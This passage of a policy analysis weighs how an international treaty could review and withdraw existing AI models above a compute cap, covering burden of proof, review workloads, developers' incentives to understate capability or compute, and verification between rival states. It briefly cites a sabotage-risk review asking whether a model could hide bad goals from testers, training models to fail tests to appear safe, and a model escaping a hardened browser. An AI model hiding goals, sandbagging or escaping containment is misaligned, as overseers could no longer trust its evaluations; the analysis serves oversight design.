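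Developers will appeal against withdrawals, but an agency can avoid some appeals by sending them a draft first, as METR did, so that errors of fact are easier to correct. A formal appeal should have a deadline and go to people who did not take part in the original decision. The drafter must also decide whether the model stays in use during an appeal. If it does, even a developer with a weak case has a reason to appeal, because appealing delays the withdrawal.

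A clearance can't be permanent, because better prompts, new software tools and further training can all make an old model more capable. If the model is open-weight, outsiders will keep trying to improve it. The agency should reopen a case when a new method produces a large gain on a similar model, when someone seriously misuses the model, or when the developer modifies it. A second review should take less work than the first. When METR returned to Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, it could reuse the redacted passages and the answers it had already received, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

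### Who must prove what

The burden of proof decides what happens to a model when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with these models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

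Opus 4.6 would have failed this part of the review if Anthropic had been required to prove safety using only its own file. It would have passed if reviewers could use any evidence they found. A government required to prove danger would have had no case.

Reviewers should be allowed to use evidence from a model's time in public use, which is one advantage of reviewing existing models over new ones. In the sabotage review, METR gave weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks without a major incident. The absence of known incidents is weaker evidence for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders would be less likely to hear of one.

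In 2026, Anthropic circulated a bill in the US Congress that would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill is a proposed domestic law and doesn't involve a compute cap, but a drafter could apply its standard to existing models.

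It would be a mistake to require governments to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent before they can withdraw a model. Suppose a government went to court to have GPT-6.2 Astra withdrawn, using the Zero Energy results as evidence. OpenAI could reply that the public version has safeguards, that nobody was defending the network in the test and that the models started with too much access. Even a judge who rejected all these arguments would need evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, which a capability test can't provide. Nearly every model above the cap would stay in use, much as if the states had applied the cap only to new training.

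The opposite rule can also be too strict, because no developer can prove that a model is harmless in every situation. METR called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide bad goals from its testers. If the agency demanded proof of no risk, it would withdraw every model, the same result as the blanket rule but with the added work of reviews.

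A better rule would require the developer to show that its model fails a published list of dangerous tasks by a stated margin, or that its safeguards withstand a stated level of attack. After that, the agency would have to identify a specific danger before it could withdraw the model. If the results were unclear, the agency would withdraw the model. The agency would withdraw some safe models under this rule, but developers would have a standard they can meet and a reason to cooperate with the tests.

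### What real assessments have taken

| Assessment | Subject | Time | Staff and other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks to a draft, 3 weeks in all | A small team, questions on more than two dozen points |
| METR, August to October 2026 | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | 11 weeks | About 2.5 full-time staff, about 15 interviews |
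| UK AI Security Institute, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to attack a network | 4 days of testing, 3 weeks to publication | 12 runs, after 5 months spent building the network |

None of these was the full review a treaty would need. In the sabotage review, METR mainly checked Anthropic's arguments and drew on measurements of Opus 4.6 it had made for other purposes. The UK institute tested for one kind of danger. A treaty review would also have to cover biological weapons, the ability to act without supervision, and the safeguards.

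METR's second assessment covered a company rather than a single model, but it is the best guide to the work involved when evaluators have deep access. The staffing figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) add up to about 27 person-weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. More staff would not necessarily have removed that uncertainty.

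Companies can work faster when they test their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a model with one already assessed takes days, and testing whether a model has a specific skill that an attacker would otherwise lack takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. Simulating a whole attack, for instance by having novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help, may take too many resources to do for every model.

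Evaluators can reuse a test, so the five months spent building Zero Energy would not recur for each model. The network would still be useful for the many existing models weaker than GPT-6 Astra. It can no longer measure the limits of the two Astra models' abilities, because both solved it every time. The institute had expected it to last much longer.

METR has the same difficulty in other areas. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable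 Tasks* (2026), and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Evaluators who time a task directly have to pay skilled people to complete it, which costs more as the tasks get longer.

Open-ended work is even harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. People had to make that judgment because no automatic check could. The result is mildly reassuring about the models, but it also means evaluators can't yet hand this part of their job to AI.

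These problems mostly affect the strongest models. A model from 2024 doesn't get harder to test when better ones come out, and existing tests will often be enough for it. An agency will probably spend most of its effort on a few recent models.

### How long the queue would be

The time needed to clear the list is

months = (models × weeks per model) ÷ (teams × 4.33),

where 4.33 is the number of weeks in a month. The inputs below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible in light of the assessments above. Each full review takes six weeks: one for the file, two for capability evaluations, one for safeguards, and two for the draft, the developer's reply and the decision. Five qualified teams work in parallel, each with five people. That makes 30 person-weeks per review, slightly more than METR's assessment at Anthropic took.

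Assume that 120 models were trained above a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Reviewing each one separately would take 120 × 6 ÷ 5 = 144 weeks, or 33 months. Now assume that the models fall into 40 families. If the strongest model in each family gets a full review and the other 80 models then get half-week checks, the full reviews take 48 weeks and the checks 8, for a total of 56 weeks, or 13 months. The same method gives the following results for higher caps.

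| Cap | Models (assumed) | Months if reviewed separately | Families (assumed) | Months if grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 120 | 33 | 40 | 13 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 17 | 20 | 6.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |

The grouped figures are optimistic because they assume that the strongest member of each family passes. If it fails, the next one needs a full review. The bottom row is probably also too low because the models above 10^26 FLOP include some of the hardest to test. If each review took 11 weeks, as METR's second assessment did, reviewing all five families at the same time would take two and a half months.

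Derivative models could overwhelm the review process. If 1,000 of them each needed a half-week check, the five teams would be busy for another 100 weeks. The agency should apply its verdict on a parent model to lightly modified copies, and review a derivative separately only if its maker has added a lot of training or specialized it in a dangerous field.

Reviewers could shorten the queue further by choosing the order carefully. They could rank the 40 families by general ability and start with five spread evenly along the ranking. If the weaker ones pass and the stronger ones fail, the boundary lies in a gap of at most six families, and a second round of five reviews would settle nearly all of those. The two rounds would take 12 weeks, plus the short checks. But in practice models don't fit neatly into a single ranking, since one that is weak at hacking may be strong in biology. Developers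 would also object to losing a model because a different company's weaker model had failed. The method is therefore better for deciding which models to examine first than for issuing final verdicts.

The total effort is modest for an international agency. The grouped review at 10^24 FLOP takes 1,400 person-weeks, or about 31 person-years if each person works 45 weeks a year. Computing costs would also be small, at least for tests like the UK institute's, where 12 runs at the median price cost about $2,000.

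Finding the people would be harder. METR already works with several leading AI companies and gives technical help to the European AI Office. When it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, the process had "no established template", according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Governments and companies would also want the same specialists to keep testing the new models that developers could still train below the cap. With two teams instead of five, the reviews would take 32 months instead of 13.

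Reopened cases would add to the work every year. If the agency had to review eight of the 40 families again each year because of new methods, and each review took the full six weeks, these repeat reviews would occupy all five teams for nearly ten weeks.

A blanket rule needs far less work at this stage. If auditors need five working days for each of 20 models close to the cap and one day for each of the other 100, the audit would take 200 working days, or eight weeks for five teams. Case-by-case review requires the same audit to identify which models are above the cap, followed by the 56 weeks of testing. This review saves some enforcement work later, since inspectors only have to shut down the models that fail. But they would also have to check that cleared models keep to their conditions, so the saving may be small.

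### What happened with 62,000 chemicals

The United States faced a much larger version of this problem when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. The Act required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but it let chemicals already on the market stay there unless the EPA acted against them. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of them and had banned or restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

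The size of the stock was only part of the reason. The EPA also had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, and to choose the least burdensome way of controlling it. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, it issued a rule against asbestos, one of the best-documented industrial hazards. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule because the agency had not met that standard. The requirement in Anthropic's bill to show imminent catastrophic risk looks at least as hard to meet, and there is much less evidence about AI models than there was about asbestos.

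Congress amended the Act in 2016, removing the least-burdensome requirement and telling the EPA to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way within three and a half years. The agency must finish each within three years, with a possible six-month extension. At 20 chemicals every three years, evaluating all 62,000 would take more than 9,000 years, so the program depends on choosing the right chemicals to evaluate.

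Deadlines helped, but the EPA didn't keep to them. It named its first ten chemicals in December 2016 and finished the last of those evaluations in January 2021, about seven months after the latest date the law allowed. It also left some uses of asbestos to a second evaluation, which it completed in 2024. In 2023 the GAO found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning.

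Models above the cap should be easier to review than the chemicals on the 1979 list. Even with a cap at 10^24 FLOP, there are probably fewer than a few hundred models, about one for every several hundred chemicals, and a small number of companies made most of them. Evaluators can run a model thousands of times in a week, whereas the harm from a chemical may take decades to appear. Companies also replace their models quickly, and many would rather retire an old one than pay for its review. The EPA could not count on manufacturers to give up a profitable chemical.

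New techniques can make a model more capable after it has passed review, a problem that chemicals don't pose. Staffing is also likely to be as much of a problem as it was for the EPA, because AI companies want to hire the same evaluators. If an agency started the 13-month schedule with five teams and soon lost two of them to better-paid jobs, the work would take about 21 months.

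## Developers' incentive to understate what they have

Even a fully staffed agency would rely on developers for much of its evidence, and a review that can end in withdrawal gives them a reason to make that evidence misleading. AI companies normally want their models to look strong, because customers pay for ability. But when a reviewer can withdraw a dangerous model, its developer gains by making it look weak. Under a blanket rule, developers would instead have a reason to understate training compute, because a model's ability wouldn't affect whether it was withdrawn.

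Developers currently report high ratings quite freely. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the top level in its own risk framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI supplied the evidence itself, including an attack in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, then released the model two days after announcing the rating.

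OpenAI lost some time because of the rating and limits who can use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but the model still went on sale. The announcement was probably good publicity among security companies. Under a clause that withdrew models at this level, the same announcement would be an admission that Astra had to be withdrawn. OpenAI's openness in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how any developer would behave in a review. Testing may not correct a developer's understatement, because test results can also understate a model's abilities, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra.

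### When understating pays

A developer that cares only about money gains from understating when

increase in the chance of clearance × value of the model > chance of detection × penalty.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya applies the same condition to states that might cheat on an AI treaty. The penalty includes everything the developer loses by being caught.

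Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That rate amounts to $68 billion a year. If a developer of this size earns half its revenue from one model and would keep selling it for another year, the model would bring in $34 billion.

Losing the model would cost the developer less than the $34 billion in revenue, since some customers would switch to its other models and it would need fewer chips. But the loss would probably exceed the missing profit, which is about $5 billion at Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%. Nolan reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and it would owe much of that whether or not it could sell the model. A reasonable middle figure is $17 billion, half the revenue.

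Suppose an honest review has a 50% chance of clearing the model, and understating raises that chance to 80%. The developer's expected gain from understating is 0.3 × $17 billion, or $5.1 billion. To deter understating, the penalty must be at least $5.1 billion divided by the chance of detection. The table gives the result for the middle value and the two extremes.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, model worth $5 billion | Model worth $17 billion | Model worth $34 billion |
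|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $7.5 billion | $26 billion | $51 billion |
| 10% | $15 billion | $51 billion | $102 billion |
| 5% | $30 billion | $102 billion | $204 billion |
| 1% | $150 billion | $510 billion | $1,020 billion |

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A company with that much could pay a $51 billion fine, but no court could collect $510 billion from it, so fines alone can't deter a large developer when detection is very unlikely.

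Existing fines are much smaller. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is about $2 billion on revenue of $68 billion. If the agency also withdrew the model immediately, being caught would cost the developer up to $19 billion, and understating would still pay whenever the chance of detection was below about a quarter. If the agency discovered the lie only after a year, the developer would already have made its money from the model and would lose only the $2 billion fine, so understating would pay even if detection were certain.

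These figures rest on assumed probabilities, and the incentive varies a lot between models. A developer gains little by understating a model that is sure to pass, or one so well known to be capable that nobody would believe a weak result. The incentive is strongest for models close to the threshold for passing review. An agency can reduce it by clearing strong models that have good safeguards, because an honest developer then has a better chance of keeping its model. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their safeguards instead, but reviewers can test those directly.

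### What makes detection more likely

A developer can't take back what it published before the agreement. Reviewers can collect its system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with new models) and benchmark scores, repeat the tests, and ask the developer to explain any shortfall. They can also check what it told investors. A developer that called a model powerful in a share prospectus and then told the agency it was weak would have misled either investors or the agency, and misleading investors is already illegal.

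But a lower score can have an honest explanation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen relevant material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A developer whose model did worse in review could claim that contamination had inflated the old score, and it might be right. Developers may also publish less once an agreement looks likely, and a model they have never released has no public record. The agency should therefore demand internal test results from before the negotiations began. These are harder to dismiss because the company used them to make its own decisions.

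Customers know what a model does in daily work. If a developer told reviewers that its model could not manage long programming tasks, logs from a few software companies could show whether that was true. Customers are less helpful on dangerous abilities, since most of them never try to attack a network or design a pathogen, and the safeguards should stop those who do. They also want to keep the model, so they may be reluctant to provide evidence against it. Competitors would benefit from its withdrawal and might volunteer evidence, which the agency would have to check carefully.

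Experts disagree about how effective whistleblower programs would be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect both these programs and staff interviews to be effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the programs' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

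A false report is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the paper for DeepSeek-V3 and 470 contributors in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5. If 199 people knew about a false report, and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^199, or 86%. With ten people it is about 10%. Many engineers would know from their own work that a compute figure was false, while a small team could prepare a misleading file on a model's abilities. Real colleagues don't decide independently, though, and those who own shares in the company would lose money by speaking up.

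The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers people who report "falsification of declarations". It cancels nondisclosure agreements that would silence them, provides confidential reporting channels, and offers asylum to them and their families. It does not pay them, because governments might see payment as rewarding citizens for betraying their country. That objection is weaker when a company made the false declaration. In larger cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects. Even a tiny fraction of the penalties in the table would be worth more than most employees' shares.

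The best protection against understatement is for evaluators to examine the model themselves, with the access to unprotected copies and records that a proper review needs anyway. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that outside evaluators test companies' internal models, partly with private benchmarks, which are harder to game. Evaluators must also be sure they have the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that its weights and code match those in service. For open-weight models this is simple, because the files are public.

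When the agency has access, a developer can't mislead it just by choosing what to put in the file. The result may still be wrong because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

These checks may each be weak alone but useful in combination. Suppose the published record would expose a lie 20% of the time, a whistleblower 10% and the evaluators' own work 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%. The penalty needed for the $17 billion model then falls from $51 billion with the whistleblower alone to $10 billion with all three. The checks are not fully independent, though, because all three could miss a model that the developer has only used internally and that few employees know well.

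Repeated checks help for a similar reason. Cankaya points out that a cheat has to avoid detection every time. If each check has a 5% chance of exposing a lie, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of exposing it. Repeating the same flawed test ten times would help much less, so a reopened review should use new tests.

### Penalties that reach every model

An agency can increase the penalty for lying about one model by suspending all of the developer's models. If half the revenue is again a fair measure of what the developer would lose, a company with Anthropic's revenue would lose $34 billion a year. The suspension would have to last 18 months to reach the $51 billion needed at a 10% chance of detection. At 20% it would have to last nine months, and at 5% three years.

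Such a suspension would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong and remove models that had legitimately passed review. Governments might refuse to impose it on a company whose models run in hospitals and banks, and a developer that expected this would ignore the threat. Threatening a few months' suspension and a large fine would be more credible. Neither penalty would do much to deter a developer that is nearly bankrupt, or one that has published its only important model and earns little from it.

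Personal liability affects people whom a company fine may not. Dean and Larsen recommend that AI companies report their use of compute through channels where false statements carry penalties, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if a mistake could count as a lie. They accept that executives might deceive the public anyway, and that employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge. A treaty could require a named executive to sign each file and state that the company has withheld no relevant test results.

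It is hard to prove that a developer lied when there is an innocent explanation. Cankaya notes that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off suspicious evidence as a malfunction, but that an inspector who treated every technical error as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. In a review, a developer accused of understating its model's abilities could blame poor testing and say that the model would have done better with more time or different prompts. Withholding evidence would be easier to punish than intending to mislead. If the developer's records contain a much stronger result that it did not submit, the agency need not prove why the other tests went badly. Developers should also have a short period to correct their submissions without penalty.

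### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests for years before outsiders discovered that they polluted far more on the road. From 2008, the company sold cars in the United States with software that applied the full pollution controls in the laboratory but not in ordinary driving. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

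The group published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after the first sales and 16 months after the road tests became public.

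About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. By 2020 the affair had cost Volkswagen more than €31 billion in fines, compensation, repurchased cars and legal costs, or roughly €2,800 per car. An American court also sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. But a company that had put the chance of detection at 10% would have expected to pay only €280 per car, which is little compared with the price of a car and so a weak deterrent.

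The threat to Volkswagen's next models seems to have worked where the published evidence had not, which is a good argument for penalties that go beyond the model under review. The road tests also support independent testing under normal conditions, in addition to the official test. But anyone can rent a car and drive it with instruments attached. An outside group could not run the equivalent of the West Virginia tests on a closed AI model without the developer's help or a legal right of access, because only the developer can provide an unprotected copy.

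Delay is a bigger problem with AI models, because most would be obsolete long before seven years were up. Even the 16 months between the published tests and the admission is longer than the year of sales assumed above. The agency must therefore be able to punish a false report after the developer has retired the model, and to recover the money the developer earned from it.

### Understating compute

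Under a blanket rule, a developer that honestly reports compute above the cap is certain to have its model withdrawn, but one that lies successfully can keep its model in use. Honesty would lose the developer of the $17 billion model that entire value, so with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $170 billion to deter lying. That is more than three times the penalty needed if each model is reviewed.

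Fewer developers could plausibly tell this lie, however. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so under a cap of 10^24 xAI would have to hide 99.8% of it. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would have to hide only about half. Suppose inspectors knew how many chips it had used and for how long, but not how efficiently. If the chips had run at 40% of their top speed, the developer could claim 20% and report 9 × 10^23 FLOP. An outside estimate based on test scores could not refute that figure, because such estimates are off by a factor of about two on average.

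Case-by-case review doesn't remove this incentive, because a developer can avoid review by reporting a compute figure below the cap. The developer gains less by lying than it would under a blanket rule, since the model might have passed review. If an honestly reported model has a 50% chance of passing, lying is worth up to $8.5 billion instead of $17 billion. Baker and colleagues observe that a rational cheat will try to get past the check least likely to catch it, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. An agency that tested models' abilities thoroughly but took compute figures on trust would encourage developers to lie about compute.

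Large training runs leave records because the developer has to buy or rent chips, pay for electricity and cool the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database describes how researchers use satellite images, permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost. Researchers can also use images to correct a company's own account. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data center in the United Arab Emirates, and reports inconsistencies between them.

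This evidence shows how much a site could have computed, but not how the developer divided the work among its models. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 H100 chips performs 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Satellite images will not show whether a run in 2025 took two hours or five. The same site needs about 12 days for 10^26 FLOP, and a run that long is easier to find in electricity and staffing records.

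Spending is a similarly imprecise guide. DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million chip-hours cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A run of that size would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, which were $17.5 billion. At the same price and efficiency, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million, or 1% of those expenses. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of catching false figures under a high cap than under a low one.

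### Evidence about runs that have already finished

Most proposals for monitoring compute would not help with past runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for continuous checks on how chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its work, inspectors check the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Cankaya would attach devices to the network cables to record evidence as each job runs, so inspectors could later examine a random sample.

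Inspectors could use such records to look back only as far as the day the system started. If a developer finished training a model in 2025 and inspectors arrived in 2027, they would see the chips answering customers' questions, but they couldn't tell from this how much computation went into the model. That is not a great drawback for controlling new training, but a clause that withdraws existing models depends on knowing how much computation past training used.

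Nuclear inspectors have long had this problem. They can account for material as a plant produces it, but reconstructing earlier production is much harder. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an estimate that past production of fissile material is uncertain by 120 metric tons either way, enough for about 5,000 weapons. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes measuring radiation damage in plastic gaskets inside enrichment equipment. AI chips have no known equivalent record of how many operations went into a particular model.

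A party with something to hide can also destroy the evidence. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) describes how North Korea unloaded a reactor's fuel so quickly in 1994 that it became impossible to work out where each fuel element had been in the reactor. Inspectors had wanted that information to check the country's account of its earlier plutonium work. A developer could delete its training logs far more easily, and this would look much like routine deletion to save storage.

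The agreement should therefore require developers to preserve their records from the day of signature, or earlier if national governments can order it. The most useful records are training code and data, logs of which chips ran when, invoices, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). With these, inspectors could rerun short stretches of the training and check whether each checkpoint leads to the next. The method isn't yet secure against a determined forger. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such reruns among the unsolved research problems.

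Inspectors who have a model's weights can also count its parameters, which leaves the number of training tokens as the only input to the standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, still in dispute. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, a cap of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 4.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek had already published a figure of 14.8 trillion, so it could hardly claim to be under the cap. A developer that had never published a figure could more easily give a false one.

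Some training records will be missing. If the agency accepts the developer's word when they are, deleting records becomes the easiest way to keep a model. If it treats every such model as above the cap, it will withdraw some that are below it, especially older models and those from universities or small companies that kept poor records. A reasonable compromise is to presume that a model is above the cap only if outsiders estimate its training compute at a fifth of the cap or more, and to let the developer rebut this with whatever records survive. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model estimated at 10^23 would then stay in use without complete logs, while the developer of one estimated at 5 × 10^23 would have to prove it was below the cap.

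## Getting rival states to agree on evaluations

Even if a developer submits an honest file and competent evaluators test its model, governments could still disagree about what the result means, and they have an interest in the answer. A vote to withdraw a leading American model would help China by weakening a competitor, while a vote to keep it would protect an American industry. States therefore have to agree on how to evaluate models before their reviewers can decide about any of them.

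### What the states would have to settle

Rival states need to agree on which dangers to test for, which tests measure those dangers, what score is too high, and who runs the tests on whose models.

A treaty should probably list only a few dangers, because agreement is easiest on abilities that neither government could want for itself. The United States and China both lose if a model helps an amateur make a virus or sabotages the people running it. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder, because both governments employ hackers and would like to have the ability themselves. Some dangers matter to only one side. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and no American reviewer would withdraw a model for failing to do so. American officials complain about Chinese developers who train models on the outputs of American ones, but China is unlikely to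 accept that as a reason to withdraw a model.

Choosing a test means fixing the prompts, the software tools, the budget and the number of attempts, all of which affect the result. Even honest teams can disagree by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a forbidden task in 10% of attempts, a single success means it fails the review, and two national teams each make 12 attempts. The chance that a given team sees no success is 0.9^12, or 28%. The chance that exactly one team sees a success is 2 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 40%. Each government could then cite the result it preferred.

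More attempts would help, because a team that sees no success in 29 attempts can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%. The median successful run with GPT-6 Astra on the UK's simulated network cost $429. At that price, 29 attempts would cost about $12,000, a small expense if it helps avoid a diplomatic dispute.

The pass mark is harder to agree on for existing models than for future ones. Negotiators often find it easier to accept a rule when they don't know whom it will hurt, but they can test existing models and find out. If the best American model scores 40 on a draft test and the best Chinese model scores 25, China can propose a maximum score of 30 and the United States 45, and both can give respectable technical reasons. The states could reduce this problem by first agreeing in words on what a model must not be able to do, and then having specialists build a new test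 that no government has run.

A state has a reason to be lenient when it tests its own models, much as a developer does, and to be harsh when it tests a rival's. This is a reason to have an international body run the tests, but doing so creates a secrecy problem.

### What testing gives away

A good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons covers the steps at which amateurs usually fail, so the questions are a partial guide to building such weapons. Questions about nuclear weapons may draw on classified work. A realistic cyber test might use unpublished software flaws, and a government that shares the test loses its exclusive knowledge of them. Sharing also spoils the test, since a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them wrongly and appear safe. But if the questions stay secret, a state whose model is judged dangerous can't check that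 they were fair.

The model needs protection too. A thief would most want the unprotected copy that evaluators need, and even someone who only collects its answers can use them to train a smaller model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that senior US officials had become more vocal about Chinese copying of this kind. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and help companies resist copying through outputs. It treats both as ways to preserve the American lead. A government that took this advice would be unlikely to welcome Chinese evaluators into an American AI company.

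The results are also sensitive. Each country's spies would know which models to steal if they saw a table showing which ones can break into a hardened network.

These problems affect the two countries unequally. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so American evaluators can download them, remove the safeguards and test them without asking anyone. Chinese evaluators can't do that with a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI. China would have to trust an American or international test, or demand access that the United States has good reason to refuse.

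One possible solution is a sealed test, in which the evaluators supply encrypted questions, the developer supplies the model, and a computer that both sides have inspected releases only the score. Neither side would see the other's secrets, but both would have to trust the computer. IFP wants the United States to build shared hardware for trying out such methods, and also a data center whose workings outsiders can fully verify. Drafters can't count on either being ready in time.

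Arms control offers a partial precedent. Scher and colleagues describe how, under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret them. Each country could therefore study the other's missiles without receiving one. Reviewers could share the logs of many AI tests in the same way, but not those of the most dangerous tests, because the log of a successful cyberattack shows how to repeat it.

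### Who decides under the existing proposals

The MIRI draft has the most detailed procedures for decisions between states. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement and needs consensus for any proactive decision. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body does the technical work, led by a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

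The technical body's own officials can test models at its facilities or in monitored data centers. The body may tell governments which tests it ran and give them a summary of the results. No state gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. The Director-General can release more detail, to states or to the public, if that may be necessary to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction. These rules are a sensible answer to much of the secrecy problem, but a government that receives only a summary must trust the technical body about the rest.

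The results of these tests would help the technical body judge whether to revise the compute thresholds and other limits, not whether an old model stays in use. The article that provides for the tests covers models that developers train, or train further, under the agreement, so the technical body would have no occasion to test an old model that nobody had modified. Scher and colleagues worry that better prompting could make an old model more capable, but in their draft they treat that as a reason to adjust the general limits.

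A drafter who wanted reviews could give this task to the technical body, but would then have to decide what happens when the council disagrees. The draft uses both possible rules. If the council is divided over a policy change, the existing policy stays in place. But a developer can't start a training run above 10^22 FLOP until inspectors from both countries approve it in writing at the site, so an objection from either one stops the run.

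The draft's dispute procedure wouldn't settle the matter either. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond within five days. If the complaint continues, the council decides whether there was a violation. With two members and a consensus rule, either member could presumably block a finding against itself.

The forum proposal that counts all the compute in a model's history is stricter, forbidding computations above its upper threshold by default. An exception needs a convincing safety case, a supermajority vote of an expert board, and the unanimous consent of the states. The experts can reject a weak safety case, but they can't override a state's political objection. If each state independently has a 90% chance of consenting, the chance that all of them consent is 81% with two states, 35% with ten, and 12% with twenty. If a rule like this were applied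 to existing models, it would withdraw nearly all of them once many states had joined.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, would give more power to the evaluators. Its proposed treaty sets a compute threshold above which an international network of AI safety institutes oversees audits of models, security and company governance. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments would not have to vote on each model, but they would have to accept the network's verdict. The proposal concerns development, so a drafter would have to extend it to models already in use.

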